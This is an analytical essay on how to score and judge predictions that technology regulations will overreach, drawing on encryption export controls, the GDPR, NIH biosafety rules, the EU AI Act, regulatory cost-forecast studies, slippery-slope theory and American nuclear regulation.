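# Do Predictions of Regulatory Overreach in Technology Come True?

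## What an overreach prediction is and how to score one

In December 2021, while the European Union was drafting a law on artificial intelligence, *More Than Meets The AI* (Barczentewicz and Mueller, 2021) warned that a school using an Excel macro to check whether applicants lived in its catchment area would be running a "high-risk AI system". Lawmakers later rewrote the definition of AI. In July 2025, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) placed standard spreadsheet software without AI features outside the new definition.

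The school's macro is an example of an overreach prediction, meaning a claim, made before or soon after a government adopts a rule, that officials will apply it far beyond its stated purpose or that it will do grossly disproportionate harm. In 2026, critics called Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to track all advanced AI chips, an "Orwellian dystopia". Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a reply by the blogger Scott Alexander, compares the plan to American controls on medicines such as Xanax, which burden doctors and pharmacists but have not produced a police state. Because this is a single precedent chosen by an advocate, we need a larger set of old warnings and a consistent way to score them to judge how often such predictions come true and how far to trust the next one.

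### Four bodies of rules

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government controlled its export as a munition from the early Cold War. Each sale abroad needed its own approved licence naming the product and the customer, according to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000). The government moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's looser rules in 1996, and in January 2000 it allowed exports of encryption with any key length to most customers after a technical review, according to *Encryption Export Controls* (Grimmett, 2001), a report for the US Congress.

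The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, took effect on 25 May 2018. It requires organisations to have a lawful ground for using personal data and to report breaches that put people at risk. It raised the maximum fine in the United Kingdom, then still a member state, from £500,000 to £17 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2017).

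The biosafety rules come from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. In 1976 it issued guidelines for experiments with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material joined from different sources. Laboratories that take NIH money must follow the guidelines' safety practices and containment requirements. On 19 August 2026, NIH released a draft replacement for research involving biohazards, according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page.

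The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems such as those that decide who gets into a school, and leaves most other systems alone. It applies in stages. The first bans took effect in February 2025. The high-risk duties start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for the rest, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which includes amendments made in 2026.

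### Five kinds of claim

People who warn of overreach often mean different things, and evidence that would settle one warning may be useless for another.

A scope claim is a prediction that officials will apply a rule to trivial or unintended cases. For example, the law firm Clifford Chance (2021) wrote that the draft AI Act's definition of AI could cover almost any spreadsheet or database tool.

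A penalty claim is a prediction that enforcers will impose ruinous or absurd sanctions. Before the GDPR took effect, for example, a rumour spread in Britain that cleaners and gardeners would face fines large enough to put them out of business.

Growth claims are predictions that legislators or regulators will tighten or extend the rule. Barczentewicz and Mueller pointed out that the Commission would be able to move a "low-risk" sector into the high-risk group later by delegated act, which amends the rule without a whole new law.

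A cost claim is a prediction of economic loss, usually given as a figure. Barczentewicz and Mueller defended an estimate by their publisher, the Center for Data Innovation, that the AI Act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion over five years.

Finally, some predict over-compliance, in which people give up lawful activity because they fear the rule or cannot tell what it allows. This is easy to confuse with a scope claim, as another British rumour about the GDPR shows. If the rumour was that the law would forbid dentists to ring patients about their appointments, it was a scope claim, and wrong. If it meant that nervous dentists would stop ringing even though the law allowed it, checking it would require asking dentists, because a lawyer's reading of the GDPR could not refute it.

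A single document can contain several of these claims, and each should be scored separately. *More Than Meets The AI* makes claims about scope, growth and cost. The macro could escape regulation even if the €30 billion estimate turned out to be right.

### Five outcomes

1. Came true. The event happened, in roughly the way the author described.
2. Came true by another route. The harm arrived through some other mechanism. Diffie and Landau give a good case. Nobody made a serious effort to get Congress to restrict the use of encryption inside the United States, yet the export rules kept strong encryption out of American products anyway. The typical computer company made more than half its sales abroad and did not want the expense of building two versions. Anyone who had predicted a domestic ban would have been wrong about the law and largely right about the result.
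3. Averted after the rule was changed. Officials altered the passage that the warning was about before the harm could happen. The school's macro belongs here provisionally, since the Commission's guidelines do not bind anyone and only the EU's Court of Justice can finally interpret the definition.
4. Did not come true. The rule kept the relevant wording, officials had the time and the power to apply it as feared, and the event did not happen.
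5. Cannot be tested. The author named no event that anyone could look for, or the rule has not yet applied, or nobody kept the records. Predictions about how regulators will enforce the AI Act's high-risk duties will stay here until at least December 2027.

It is important to score a narrowed rule as a third outcome, separate from false alarms and successful predictions. If it counts as a false alarm, critics appear to have overreacted, although their complaints may be the reason nothing happened. Counting it as a success would credit every critic of the draft, including those whose reading of it no court would have shared.

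Hedged wording also makes predictions harder to score. Clifford Chance wrote that the definition of AI in the 2021 draft "could capture" almost any business software. That was a reasonable reading of the text, because the draft's list of AI techniques included logic-based and statistical approaches, and a great deal of ordinary software uses one or the other. But an overreach prediction is about how officials will apply a rule, and a warning that says only what a rule "could" cover would never be wrong if it were scored as a reading of the text. It should therefore be scored on whether regulators apply the definition that broadly.

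### What makes a prediction scorable

Four things are necessary: a named author, a date, a checkable event, and some idea of what would have happened without the rule.

Many of the best-known predictions can't be traced to anyone who made them. We know the claims about cleaners, gardeners and dentists from Elizabeth Denham, then the UK's Information Commissioner, who listed them as myths in order to rebut them. Ropes & Gray repeat her examples without saying who made the claims, which may have started as a consultant's remark at a conference or as a joke. Marking such a claim wrong damages nobody's credibility, because we don't know who made it. Stories told against the critics have the same weakness. Alexander recalls hearing about a Washington insider whose Silicon Valley contacts insisted that only a world dictatorship could enforce a scheme that had governed eggs or milk for fifty years.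 He admits that he can't find the source.

A prediction's date shows which version of the law its author was reading. Warnings from 2021 about the AI Act concern a draft that defined AI by a list of techniques in an annex. The final Act instead defines an AI system partly by its capacity to infer how to generate outputs, and its official commentary excludes software that only follows rules written by people. If a 2021 warning is quoted in 2026 without its date, a critic who described the draft correctly can appear to have been wrong.

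A checkable event is something a stranger could look up. "Surveillance state" is too vague to check, which is why Alexander asks his opponents to name the particular downsides they fear. A fine that closes a gardening business can be checked, since regulators publish fines and businesses leave records. Claims that a rule will grow are harder to score because a rule can expand in one respect and shrink in another, so the scorer has to specify beforehand what is supposed to grow. For example, the draft biosafety policy would extend NIH's rules from recombinant molecules to biohazards in general, but it might reduce reporting from some laboratories. In ordinary laboratories at the second of the four containment levels, the present guidelines require immediate notice of any accident that causes an overt exposure. NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026) ties one of the new reporting triggers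 at that level to treatment beyond basic first aid, so some laboratories might report less, depending on how officials read the other triggers.

Working out what would have happened without the rule is seldom easy. For penalties, there is sometimes a simple baseline. The UK regulator closed 17,300 cases in 2016/17, under the older law, and 16 of them ended in a fine, fewer than one in a thousand, so it would be clear if fines had become common afterwards. Costs are harder to assess. The US software industry argued for years that export controls on encryption were losing it foreign business, and a 1996 government study, which Grimmett summarises, tried to check this. It found that the controls had limited American market share in 14 countries and had little or no effect in 7 others. It also found that American firms had kept pace with foreign demand overall, though some smaller firms could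 not manage separate products for home and export. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, co-wrote the study and had an interest in keeping the controls, so the finding that firms kept pace with demand deserves less trust than the finding of lost market share in 14 countries.

The argument over the €30 billion has the same gap, because both sides were guessing what would happen in Europe without the Act, and most of the difference between their figures comes from that guess. Supporters of the AI Act replied that only about 10% of AI systems would count as high-risk and that most affected firms already had quality management systems, so much of the spending would have happened anyway. Barczentewicz and Mueller answered that the true cost lay in companies that would now never be founded. Even according to the study behind the 10% figure, the real proportion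 is unknown, and a survey can't include companies that don't exist.

These tests apply equally to reassurances. Denham called it "scaremongering" to suggest that her office would make early examples of organisations for minor infringements, or that maximum fines would become the norm. Her denial is a prediction with an author, a date and a checkable event, so it is easier to score than the rumours she was answering.

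### Three difficulties

Even a prediction that passes all four tests can mislead, partly because lawmakers may rewrite a rule in response to the warning. A prediction that fails because people act on it is called self-defeating. In late 1999 the US Commerce Department published draft rules relaxing the encryption controls. Companies, privacy groups and internet advocates criticised the draft, and in January 2000 the department issued a version that relaxed the controls further. Lawmakers negotiating the AI Act faced pressure in both directions. The Council, which represents the member states, proposed to narrow the definition drastically, and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch protested that this would turn the Act into a "paper tiger".

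The order of events doesn't prove in either case that the warnings caused the change. Governments have their own reasons for narrowing a rule, and a ministry that wants fewer limits on its own software will welcome a story about school spreadsheets. The strongest evidence would be a document in which the drafters give the objection as their reason. Without one, the record shows only that the rule changed after the warning, which is all the third outcome means.

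The predictions people remember are also not a fair sample. Absurd ones last because they are funny and because regulators collect them for rebuttal. Some were never sincere forecasts. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) said in a 2017 post, *GDPR is an evolution in data protection, not a burdensome revolution*, that some of the scaremongering "seems commercially driven". Firms that sell compliance advice gain from frightened customers, whatever they think of the law. So a list of famous GDPR myths will make critics of regulation look worse than they are.

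The bias can also run the other way. An opponent of regulation will remember the few warnings that came true, and some burdensome rules arrive without any warning. Alexander gives the example of US chip rules from January 2026, which require chipmakers to obtain bank-style identity checks on their customers and proof that those customers check their own. He recalls no complaint from the people who later denounced Plan A. He was relying on memory and arguing a case, but his example shows how a collection made only of warnings can miss a rule altogether. The remedy is to choose the rule first and then gather every dated prediction about it, including the dull ones. A base rate, meaning how often something has happened in a set of comparable past cases, has little value without this step.

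The last difficulty is that a predicted overreach can come true through fear of prosecution, which a count of convictions would miss. In the 1970s an NSA employee unofficially told a professional engineering body that a conference talk by Stanford researchers on a new form of encryption could break export law. The speakers consulted the university's lawyers and went ahead, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Researchers without a university's lawyers might well have cancelled, leaving no case to count. A federal grand jury also investigated Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the email encryption program PGP, for over a year before dropping the matter without explanation.

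The GDPR produced smaller examples of the same problem. In a 2018 post reprinted in *Is Father Christmas in breach of data protection regulations*, Steve Wood, the ICO's deputy commissioner, discussed the belief that schools needed express consent to contact parents about their stalls at the Christmas fair, which a member of the regulator's own staff had encountered. The school did not need consent, because the law offers other grounds for using a parent's contact details. The rule may be partly to blame, since it is long and hard for volunteers to read. The people who had spent two years saying that everything now needed consent may also be partly to blame, in which case their warnings helped cause the harm they described.

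How such a case scores depends on the original claim. If the author predicted over-compliance, the prediction came true. If the author predicted fines for school fairs, and the fair suffered without a fine, it came true, but through a different mechanism. Counting the harm is harder, because prosecutions and fines leave a public record, while a school's decision not to make a phone call leaves none. A count based on enforcement therefore gives a minimum for the harm, and we cannot tell from the anecdotes how much greater the actual harm is.

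## The view that such warnings are usually false alarms

Scott Alexander, the blogger who defended the chip-tracking plan, accepts that rules do harm that never reaches a court. He is a psychiatrist, and American controls on addictive medicines make him fill out extra forms and argue with pharmacists. His patients miss prescriptions when something goes wrong, and shortages occasionally leave them without the drug. In July 2026 he argued that strict regulation normally looks like this, and that anyone who predicts something far worse should explain why.

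### Annoyance as the starting assumption

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander begins with two ways a rule can do damage. It can hurt people who want the thing it restricts, as a ban on cocaine hurts people who enjoy cocaine. Its enforcement can also hurt everybody else, as when the cocaine ban led to police raids without warning, stop-and-frisk searches and Mexican cartels. He takes words like "dystopia" to be claims about enforcement, since nobody would call a slightly more expensive computer chip tyranny.

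He then looks at an industry that already has similar rules. Factories that make Xanax or Adderall register with the government and submit to inspections. Pharmacies do the same, prove that their premises are secure, and enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can check. Yet a month's supply of Xanax costs about $14, and companies keep releasing new versions of the controlled stimulants, though he thinks most of the changes are trivial. People who don't make, prescribe or take these drugs barely notice the system.

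From this Alexander derives what he calls a prior, the belief to start from before looking at details. He expects rules like those in the chip plan to make an industry more annoying to work in, moving it from about the 50th percentile of American industries to about the 95th. Prices would rise a little, and the balance between freedom and oppression would hardly change. The percentiles are guesses. Alexander's own guess was a move from the 40th to the 75th, a chip expert he consulted guessed 20th to 95th, and the AI model Claude Fable's estimate was 60th to 97th. He published a gloomier figure than his own, which is fair to his opponents. He then asks them to name the particular harm they expect, and he names one himself by conceding that the plan's ban on new downloadable AI models would be a real loss of freedom.

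Alexander's demand for a named harm is reasonable, but his choice of comparison is weaker. The same American statute controls cocaine and Xanax, yet it led to raids and cartels for cocaine and mostly paperwork for Xanax. The difference probably depends on how many people want to evade the rule and how easily someone can supply them. Alexander answers this well for chips, since there are fewer chip factories than Xanax factories and bigger companies own them. That answer would fail for a rule against publishing certain computer code, which anyone with a laptop could break. His starting assumption therefore suits rules that apply to a few large firms, and it becomes less reliable as a rule applies to more people.

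Alexander also mentions that his bank knows who sold him a $9.99 sandwich and would alert the government if the seller were Iranian. He argues that people who accept this should not panic about chip inspections. But the example also shows how quickly people stop noticing a rule. If nobody complains about a system after twenty years, the original warning may have been wrong, or people may have got used to what it warned about.

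### Three stock objections

The economist Albert Hirschman offered a reason why warnings about very different reforms sound so similar. Hirschman (1988), in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, a lecture drawn from the draft of his 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, studied the opposition to civil rights after the French Revolution, to wider voting rights in the nineteenth century and to the welfare state in the twentieth. Opponents could seldom attack the aim of a reform, because the public approved of it. So they endorsed the aim and attacked the method, and he found that they kept returning to the same arguments:

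- Perversity: the reform will produce the opposite of what it intends.
- Futility: the reform will leave everything important as it was.
- Jeopardy: the reform will destroy some earlier, hard-won gain.

Most predictions of overreach are jeopardy arguments, in which the critic agrees that safety or privacy is desirable but says the rule will sacrifice free speech, open research or small business to achieve it.

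Hirschman spent most of the lecture on perversity. In 1833 the English writer Edward Bulwer-Lytton blamed poor relief for creating distress, and in 1984 the American writer Charles Murray said much the same of US welfare programmes. Repetition doesn't make an argument false, and Hirschman said he was not trying to refute either man. He gave separate reasons to think that perverse effects are rarer than the people who predict them claim. Side effects usually cancel only part of a benefit. Seat belts, for example, may make some drivers careless, but they probably don't increase total deaths. Governments also make policy in small repeated steps, so officials have a good chance of noticing and correcting mistakes.

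He had checked one case himself, a 1936 Colombian land law. Most local accounts claimed that the law had backfired because landowners evicted the tenants it was supposed to turn into owners. After going through the historical record, he concluded that the law had several useful results and that its critics had defamed it.

Hirschman's history of English poor relief shows what can happen when a government believes such a warning. In 1834 Parliament accepted that relief encouraged idleness and made the workhouse the only form of help. Workhouses separated families and made inmates wear special clothing, and the policy provoked riots. Hirschman thought the experience discredited the perversity argument in England for a long time afterwards. People who regard most warnings as false alarms can fairly add this to their case, because people are also harmed when a government abandons or distorts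 a reform out of misplaced fear.

However, some of the alarms were accurate. Hirschman notes that Edmund Burke predicted in 1790, before the Terror and Bonaparte, that the French Revolution would end in oligarchy. A reviewer in Chronicles, a conservative American magazine, replied to the book that the stock arguments of both left and right have some basis in reality. Reformers have their own stock argument, that disaster will follow unless the government acts at once. In an essay for The American Prospect, Hirschman advised them to drop it and look for the real dangers in their proposals, which opponents are good at spotting. A familiar objection should therefore be checked like any other, and researchers have checked many forecasts of cost.

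### Forecast costs and actual costs

The best-known study is Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson's *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (2000). It compared agencies' advance cost estimates for 28 rules, mostly American ones on pollution and workplace safety, with later studies of what the rules had cost. The agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only 3.

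The other 11 were not all accurate. An earlier version, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson's *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), covers 25 rules and describes the method in detail. The researchers asked more than 50 specialists to suggest rules and kept only those with an estimate from a competent agency and a fairly detailed follow-up study. They generally called an estimate accurate if the later figure was within 25% of it. On total cost, 12 estimates were too high, 2 were too low and 5 were accurate. They could not tell whether the other 6 were accurate.

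*Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011), by an economist at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), later collected the other reviews. The table shows the counts it reports from three of them, beside the 2000 study.

| Review | Whose forecasts | Rules | Too high | About right | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, 2000 | Regulators, mostly US | 28 | 14 | 11 (including unclear cases) | 3 |
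| US Office of Management and Budget, 2005 | US regulators | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| MacLeod and colleagues, 2006 | UK regulators | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Hodges, 1997 | US industry | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

High estimates outnumber low ones in every row, though the margin in the Office of Management and Budget's review is small, and that review took nine of its cases from Harrington and colleagues. The last row matters most for judging critics, since it covers forecasts by the regulated firms. In 11 of the 12 cases, industry had forecast more than double the eventual cost. In the famous case of acid rain, industry put the cost of cutting sulphur dioxide from power stations as high as $1,500 a ton, but by 1999 a permit to emit a ton cost about $150. Harrington and colleagues were still wary of Hodges's work, because he and a co-author had sometimes compared a forecast with a later forecast, and had not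 properly worked out what firms would have done without the rule.

### Why the estimates run high

Many rules set a limit and let firms choose how to meet it. The agency often has to show that some existing technology can meet the limit, so it bases its cost estimate on that technology. Firms will buy it only if they can't find anything cheaper, which makes the estimate closer to a ceiling than to a best guess.

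Sometimes a cheaper method becomes available after the estimate is made. When the agency estimated the cost of phasing out CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, nobody could commercially produce the compound that most new American cars' air conditioners would use a few years later. In other cases, people adjust to the rule. Officials once estimated that a strict limit on a toxic chemical in cattle would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 animals. After the limit took effect, farmers changed their practices and had to destroy three.

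Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021) found the same pattern in newer research. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* covers 28 studies of 13 EPA rules, and for 10 of the rules firms had complied in ways the agency had not expected. For example, the agency expected most car factories to install expensive equipment to clean up fumes from their paint shops, but the carmakers mostly changed the paint instead.

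Cost estimates also turn out too high for reasons other than ingenuity. Agencies often soften a rule late in the process without updating the estimate, and one study that Harrington and colleagues cite found cost-saving changes during the drafting of all 12 rules it examined. On the five-outcome scale, some of those forecasts of high cost would count as averted after the rule was changed. Firms also complain when an estimate is too low, while nobody has much reason to complain when it is too high, so only the low estimates get corrected. Delay can also make a forecast look wrong. If industry protests and wins two more years, engineers can use the time to find a cheaper method, and the protest then looks foolish even though the original estimate might have been right for the original deadline.

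A rule can also cost less than forecast because it achieves less. American regulators' estimates of cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, were too low about as often as they were too high. Their estimates of total cost were too high largely because they had misjudged how much pollution the rules would remove. Spending on a 1976 standard for coke ovens fell far below the forecast mainly because companies did not fully comply. The benefits were also smaller than promised. According to the Cato Institute, a later set of reviews by the research group Resources for the Future found that officials had overestimated the benefits of 10 of 22 rules or requirements by at least a quarter. If this evidence is a reason to discount critics' cost figures, it is also a reason to discount supporters' promises.

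### Wrong most of the time, right on average

Simpson argues that these counts do not prove bias. Suppose a rule will cost either 50 or 150, with equal chances. An unbiased forecaster predicts the average, 100. Half the time the forecast is twice the real cost, and half the time it is two-thirds of it. The average ratio of forecast to real cost is one and a third, so the forecaster seems to exaggerate by a third despite being right on average.

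Counting how many estimates were too high and how many too low can mislead in a similar way. If most rules turn out cheap and a few turn out ruinously expensive, a forecast that correctly gives the average cost will be too high for most rules. Simpson tested for bias with the 18 rules for which he could find usable figures, from the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and Britain. He fitted a line relating forecast to actual cost. Forecasts that were right on average would give a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, and he got 0.95 and −0.09, both within the margin of error. Eighteen rules are too few to rule out a moderate bias, but they show that individual forecasts can be very inaccurate, since the ratio of forecast to later cost ran from about 0.2 to 11.

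Fraas and colleagues were similarly cautious and declined to draw a general conclusion. They could judge whether estimates of total cost were too high or too low for only 3 of their 13 rules. Two estimates were probably too high and one was about right. For cost per unit, four were probably too high and two too low, at least for some of the firms. In one case, the EPA expected too much from innovation. It counted on large supplies of ethanol from grasses and farm waste, but the industry never managed to make enough.

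The same reasoning applies to predictions of overreach. Even if nine warnings in ten are false, the tenth may describe a harm serious enough to justify listening to all of them. Calling the warnings "usually false alarms" leaves out how serious the harm is when critics are right.

### From pollution to scope and growth

The reviews in the table cover fields such as pollution, workplace safety, vehicles and energy, and none includes a rule on software, personal data or publishing. The samples are unrepresentative even within those fields, because researchers study rules for which data exist. Eight of the 25 rules in the 1999 version used market incentives such as tradable permits, which regulators seldom use and which tend to cost less than expected.

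The studies also measure only some of the costs. Agencies rarely count management attention, disrupted production or investments that firms never make, and follow-up studies leave them out too so that the comparison is fair. Some economy-wide models put the long-run cost of regulation 30% to 50% above what firms spend on compliance, so an agency's estimate could exceed direct spending and still fall short of the full cost. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* makes this objection in reply to an essay in which Alexander put the cost of AI safety rules at 1% or 2% of the cost of training a model. The reply points to Facebook, where about 2,000 of 80,000 employees (2.5%) work in the legal department, and argues that they slow the company down by far more than that percentage. This is plausible, but the blogger doesn't measure the slowdown.

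Compliance spending can even be low because of the harm critics feared, if people comply by doing less of what the rule regulates. Some paper mills met an EPA rule partly by making less bleached paper, which reduced the equipment they needed to buy. That may be a good result for paper. But a researcher who stops publishing because a rule is hard to understand also spends very little on compliance, and a study of compliance spending would count that rule as inexpensive.

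Cost estimates can also be wrong because an agency misjudges what a rule covers. Harrington and colleagues describe an analysis of five EPA rules on waste. In three of them, the agency left certain discarded items, such as batteries and fluorescent lamps, out of its cost estimate, partly because it was unsure whether the rules covered them. The rules did cover them, but the agency later exempted the lamps and batteries, at an estimated saving of $200 million. A warning that hazardous-waste rules would apply to fluorescent lamps would therefore have been correct, at least until the exemption.

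The cost studies contain almost no evidence on whether regulatory programmes grow. Harrington and colleagues deliberately avoided asking whether programmes expand beyond what legislators intended, partly because they found it hard to put the question in a testable form. They did record the critics' favourite example, Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up toxic waste. It began with Love Canal and a few other large sites and, according to the critics, went on to dominate the country's environmental policy.

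## The view that technology rules do outgrow their purpose

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the American law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) defined a slippery slope as any situation in which decision A, which you might like, makes it materially more likely that other people will adopt decision B, which you oppose. This definition provides a more usable way to ask whether rules grow.

Under this definition, B doesn't have to follow logically from A. Volokh argues that the people who vote for A don't control the later decision about B. Other voters, legislators and judges do, and A may have changed their reasons for accepting or refusing it. This is his answer to the usual objection to slippery-slope arguments, that a sensible legislature can accept A and refuse B.

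### How a small rule leads to a larger one

Volokh gives a hypothetical example of a city that is considering video cameras on its street lamps. Of the voters, 20% want no cameras, 20% want cameras only if the police soon erase the tapes and don't use face recognition, and 60% want cameras with permanent archives and face recognition. Three in ten voters in each of the last two groups vote no because of the expense, so a proposal for the full system gets 42% and fails, while the modest system gets 56% and passes. A few years later the cameras are already up, expense no longer deters anyone, and the full system wins with 60%. The voters who wanted only the modest system have helped bring about the outcome they liked least, although nobody has changed their mind about privacy.

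A register can make the next step easier in the same way. A government that doesn't know who owns guns would have to search every home to confiscate them, and the US Constitution forbids such searches. With a registration list, the police know where to look, and a judge may have grounds to issue warrants. Confiscation did follow registration in England, New York City and Australia, though Volokh says it is impossible to be sure that registration helped cause it. This argument is a better objection to the chip-tracking plan than the word "dystopia". It is about what a later government could easily do with a register, whereas Scott Alexander's comparison with Xanax is about how annoying a register is to live with.

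People who evade a rule can also create demand for a stricter one. Some voters mildly oppose a ban on marijuana but object more strongly when people ignore a law. They would vote against a harsh ban if the drug were legal, but once a lightly enforced ban exists, they vote to enforce it harshly.

Laws also affect what people believe. Few voters study pharmacology, so many reasonably assume that if Congress banned a drug, it is probably dangerous. Volokh expects this effect to be strongest when a subject is complicated and most people have no firm opinion on it but trust the lawmakers. People may also take a broader lesson from a law than the law supports. Red-light cameras photograph only drivers who run a red light, but some voters will conclude that the police may photograph traffic offenders, and others that the police may record anything that happens in public, which would justify cameras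 on every street.

A rule can also reduce the number of people who would oppose the next one. Volokh imagines a town where half the voters own guns. Gun owners oppose a handgun ban by 80 to 20, and everyone else supports it by 75 to 25, so the ban loses with 47.5% of the vote. The town then requires expensive safety classes for new buyers, and over the years gun owners fall to 40% of voters. The ban now wins with 53%, even though opinion within each group has not changed. New programmes can also add supporters by creating officials and beneficiaries who want them to expand.

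Finally, each step may be too small for anyone to fight. Most people don't own a .50-calibre rifle or know anyone who does, so they would hardly notice a ban. Reporters also lose interest, because the sixth change in a series is less newsworthy. Some politicians take small steps for this reason. After Stockton, California, banned assault rifles, its mayor told ABC News, "I think you have to do it a step at a time."

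### Vague words and later readers

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, whose 1985 article *Slippery Slopes* began much of this debate, pointed out that boundaries are hard to keep over time. The people who draft a rule may understand exactly where it should stop, but those who apply it later may be unable or unwilling to see the same distinction. Vague language makes this more likely. *The Constraining and Enabling Roles of Precedent* (2005), a post by the economist Glen Whitman on the blog Agoraphilia, describes how this happens in court. A judge extends a vague term slightly beyond the last case, the next judge starts from that decision, and after enough small extensions the term covers something the rule's drafters would have rejected immediately.

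The Volokh Conspiracy, the blog Volokh founded, gives the example of a court that allows universities to ban racial slurs because the benefits of a ban outweigh the costs. Supporters may promise that this test would never justify banning a reasoned argument about differences between the sexes. But the test is so flexible that a later judge could decide it justifies that ban too.

Schauer wanted anyone who predicts a slide to show that the first decision makes the feared later one, which he called the "danger case", more likely. He did not think vagueness was enough. The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, illustrates his point with the US government's power to tax income. On paper the power would allow a rate of 100%, but politicians have no reason to wreck the economy, so the open-ended wording does no harm. A scope claim likewise needs evidence that an official has a reason to read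 the text broadly.

### Evidence that slides happen

Most of Volokh's examples are hypothetical, and he says the subject "cries out for empirical research". But he provides two dated statements that can be checked, and both are reassurances that later events undermined. In one, a Kentucky newspaper in 1994 dismissed as "arrant nonsense" the idea that a law against hate crimes would lead to acceptance of gay marriage. Vermont's Supreme Court later ruled that the state must give same-sex couples most of the rights of married people. The court gave as one of its main reasons that the legislature had already passed laws protecting gay people, including a hate-crime law.

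The other reassurance came from Princeton, New Jersey, where a local health official wanted to restrict cigarette machines to keep them away from children. She said in 1993 that this would not lead to a total ban on smoking in public places. In 2000 her commission banned smoking in restaurants and bars. The sequence fits the prediction, but opinion about smoking was changing across the United States, and the town might have passed the ban even if it had never restricted the machines.

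Many people welcome both outcomes, so a prediction of growth can come true without anyone having shown that the growth was harmful. Looking only at slides is also a problem because, as Rizzo and Whitman note in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, warnings of a slide can prevent it, which leaves fewer slides to observe. A legislature that refuses a modest rule may also provoke the public into demanding a severe one. Volokh accepts this and deliberately limits himself to the question of how likely A is to lead to B.

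### Who gains when a rule grows

Hirschman was optimistic because he thought governments act in small steps and can correct their mistakes. Public choice theory gives a reason to doubt this. It assumes that politicians and officials respond to their own incentives, just as buyers and sellers do. If a rule helps a few organised groups a great deal and harms everyone else a little, the groups will lobby to keep it and the rest will hardly notice.

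Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies this argument to technology. He describes a cycle, running from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then pass laws against it. He argues that legislators lack the detailed knowledge to write good rules for something that is still changing, so they rely on the industry, and the largest companies shape the rules. He would rather courts apply old general laws, such as those on fraud and negligence, to new cases.

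His recent example is a Mississippi law that requires social media companies to check their users' ages. Two small competitors of the largest platforms had trouble with it. Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it did not have the means to comply. This is good evidence that compliance costs can protect large firms, but weaker evidence that large firms wrote the rule, since NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, sued to block it.

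Two other parts of Dickinson's argument are hard to reconcile with the idea that rules keep growing. He says that American agencies now face so many procedural requirements that they avoid making formal rules, which leaves old ones out of date. But those requirements make it hard to tighten a rule as well as loosen one, except through guidance and informal enforcement, which get less public scrutiny. His preferred remedy is gradual decisions by judges, which Whitman and Volokh describe as one way a vague rule expands.

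In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Tabarrok (2024) argues that a rule may be diverted from its purpose as well as expanded. Environmental campaigners in the 1970s won the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of projects. Tabarrok says that oil and gas projects later gained exemptions that solar and wind farms did not, so the law now obstructs clean energy. He expects AI safety rules to be diverted in the same way. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, one senator quoted OpenAI's chief executive describing superhuman AI as a threat to humanity's existence, then suggested the executive might have meant its effect on jobs. Other senators asked about royalties for musicians and local news.

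Tabarrok also thinks governments are poorly suited to dealing with catastrophic risk, because most of the victims would live abroad or in the future and so could not vote. He thinks governments would keep building military AI while restricting civilian uses, as they did with nuclear technology.

His opponents who replied on the forum LessWrong shared much of his pessimism. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, said supporters of regulation already knew it often misfires, and that he himself had called capture by industry the most likely outcome. He still supported regulation because he thought the world was in greater danger without it. He wanted specific measures that he thought would be harder to corrupt, such as making companies report publicly what their internal systems can do. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, distrusted any argument that a bad policy is worth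 trying because the alternative is hopeless. He said people who believe that should be especially careful not to make things worse, in case they are wrong.

Another commenter asked why anyone would entrust humanity's survival to firms that care about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that owners do care about the future, because it affects the sale price of what they own. A farmer about to retire won't exhaust his soil, since that would lower the price of the farm. This works for soil because a buyer can inspect it and the farmer bears the loss, but it doesn't work for a catastrophe that would fall mainly on people who own no shares in the company. Tabarrok concedes that firms' incentives are badly misaligned in important ways. He gives good reasons to expect bad AI rules, but he does not show that those rules would be worse than having none.

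### American nuclear power

People who believe that technology rules outgrow their purpose usually mention nuclear power first. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast that reactors would provide 55.8% of American electricity by 2000. They have provided about 20% since the late 1980s, and nobody started building a new reactor in the United States between 1978 and 2013.

Critics often blame a standard known as ALARA, which requires plants to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", taking account of technology and cost. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inherited an earlier version of the standard when it took over safety regulation in 1975. Unlike a fixed limit, ALARA does not specify a dose that is low enough. Each improvement in shielding makes a lower dose achievable, and if reactors become cheaper, their owners can afford to spend more on reducing the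 dose. The critics argue that "reasonable" spending therefore rises until nuclear power has lost its price advantage, even though the wording of the standard stays the same.

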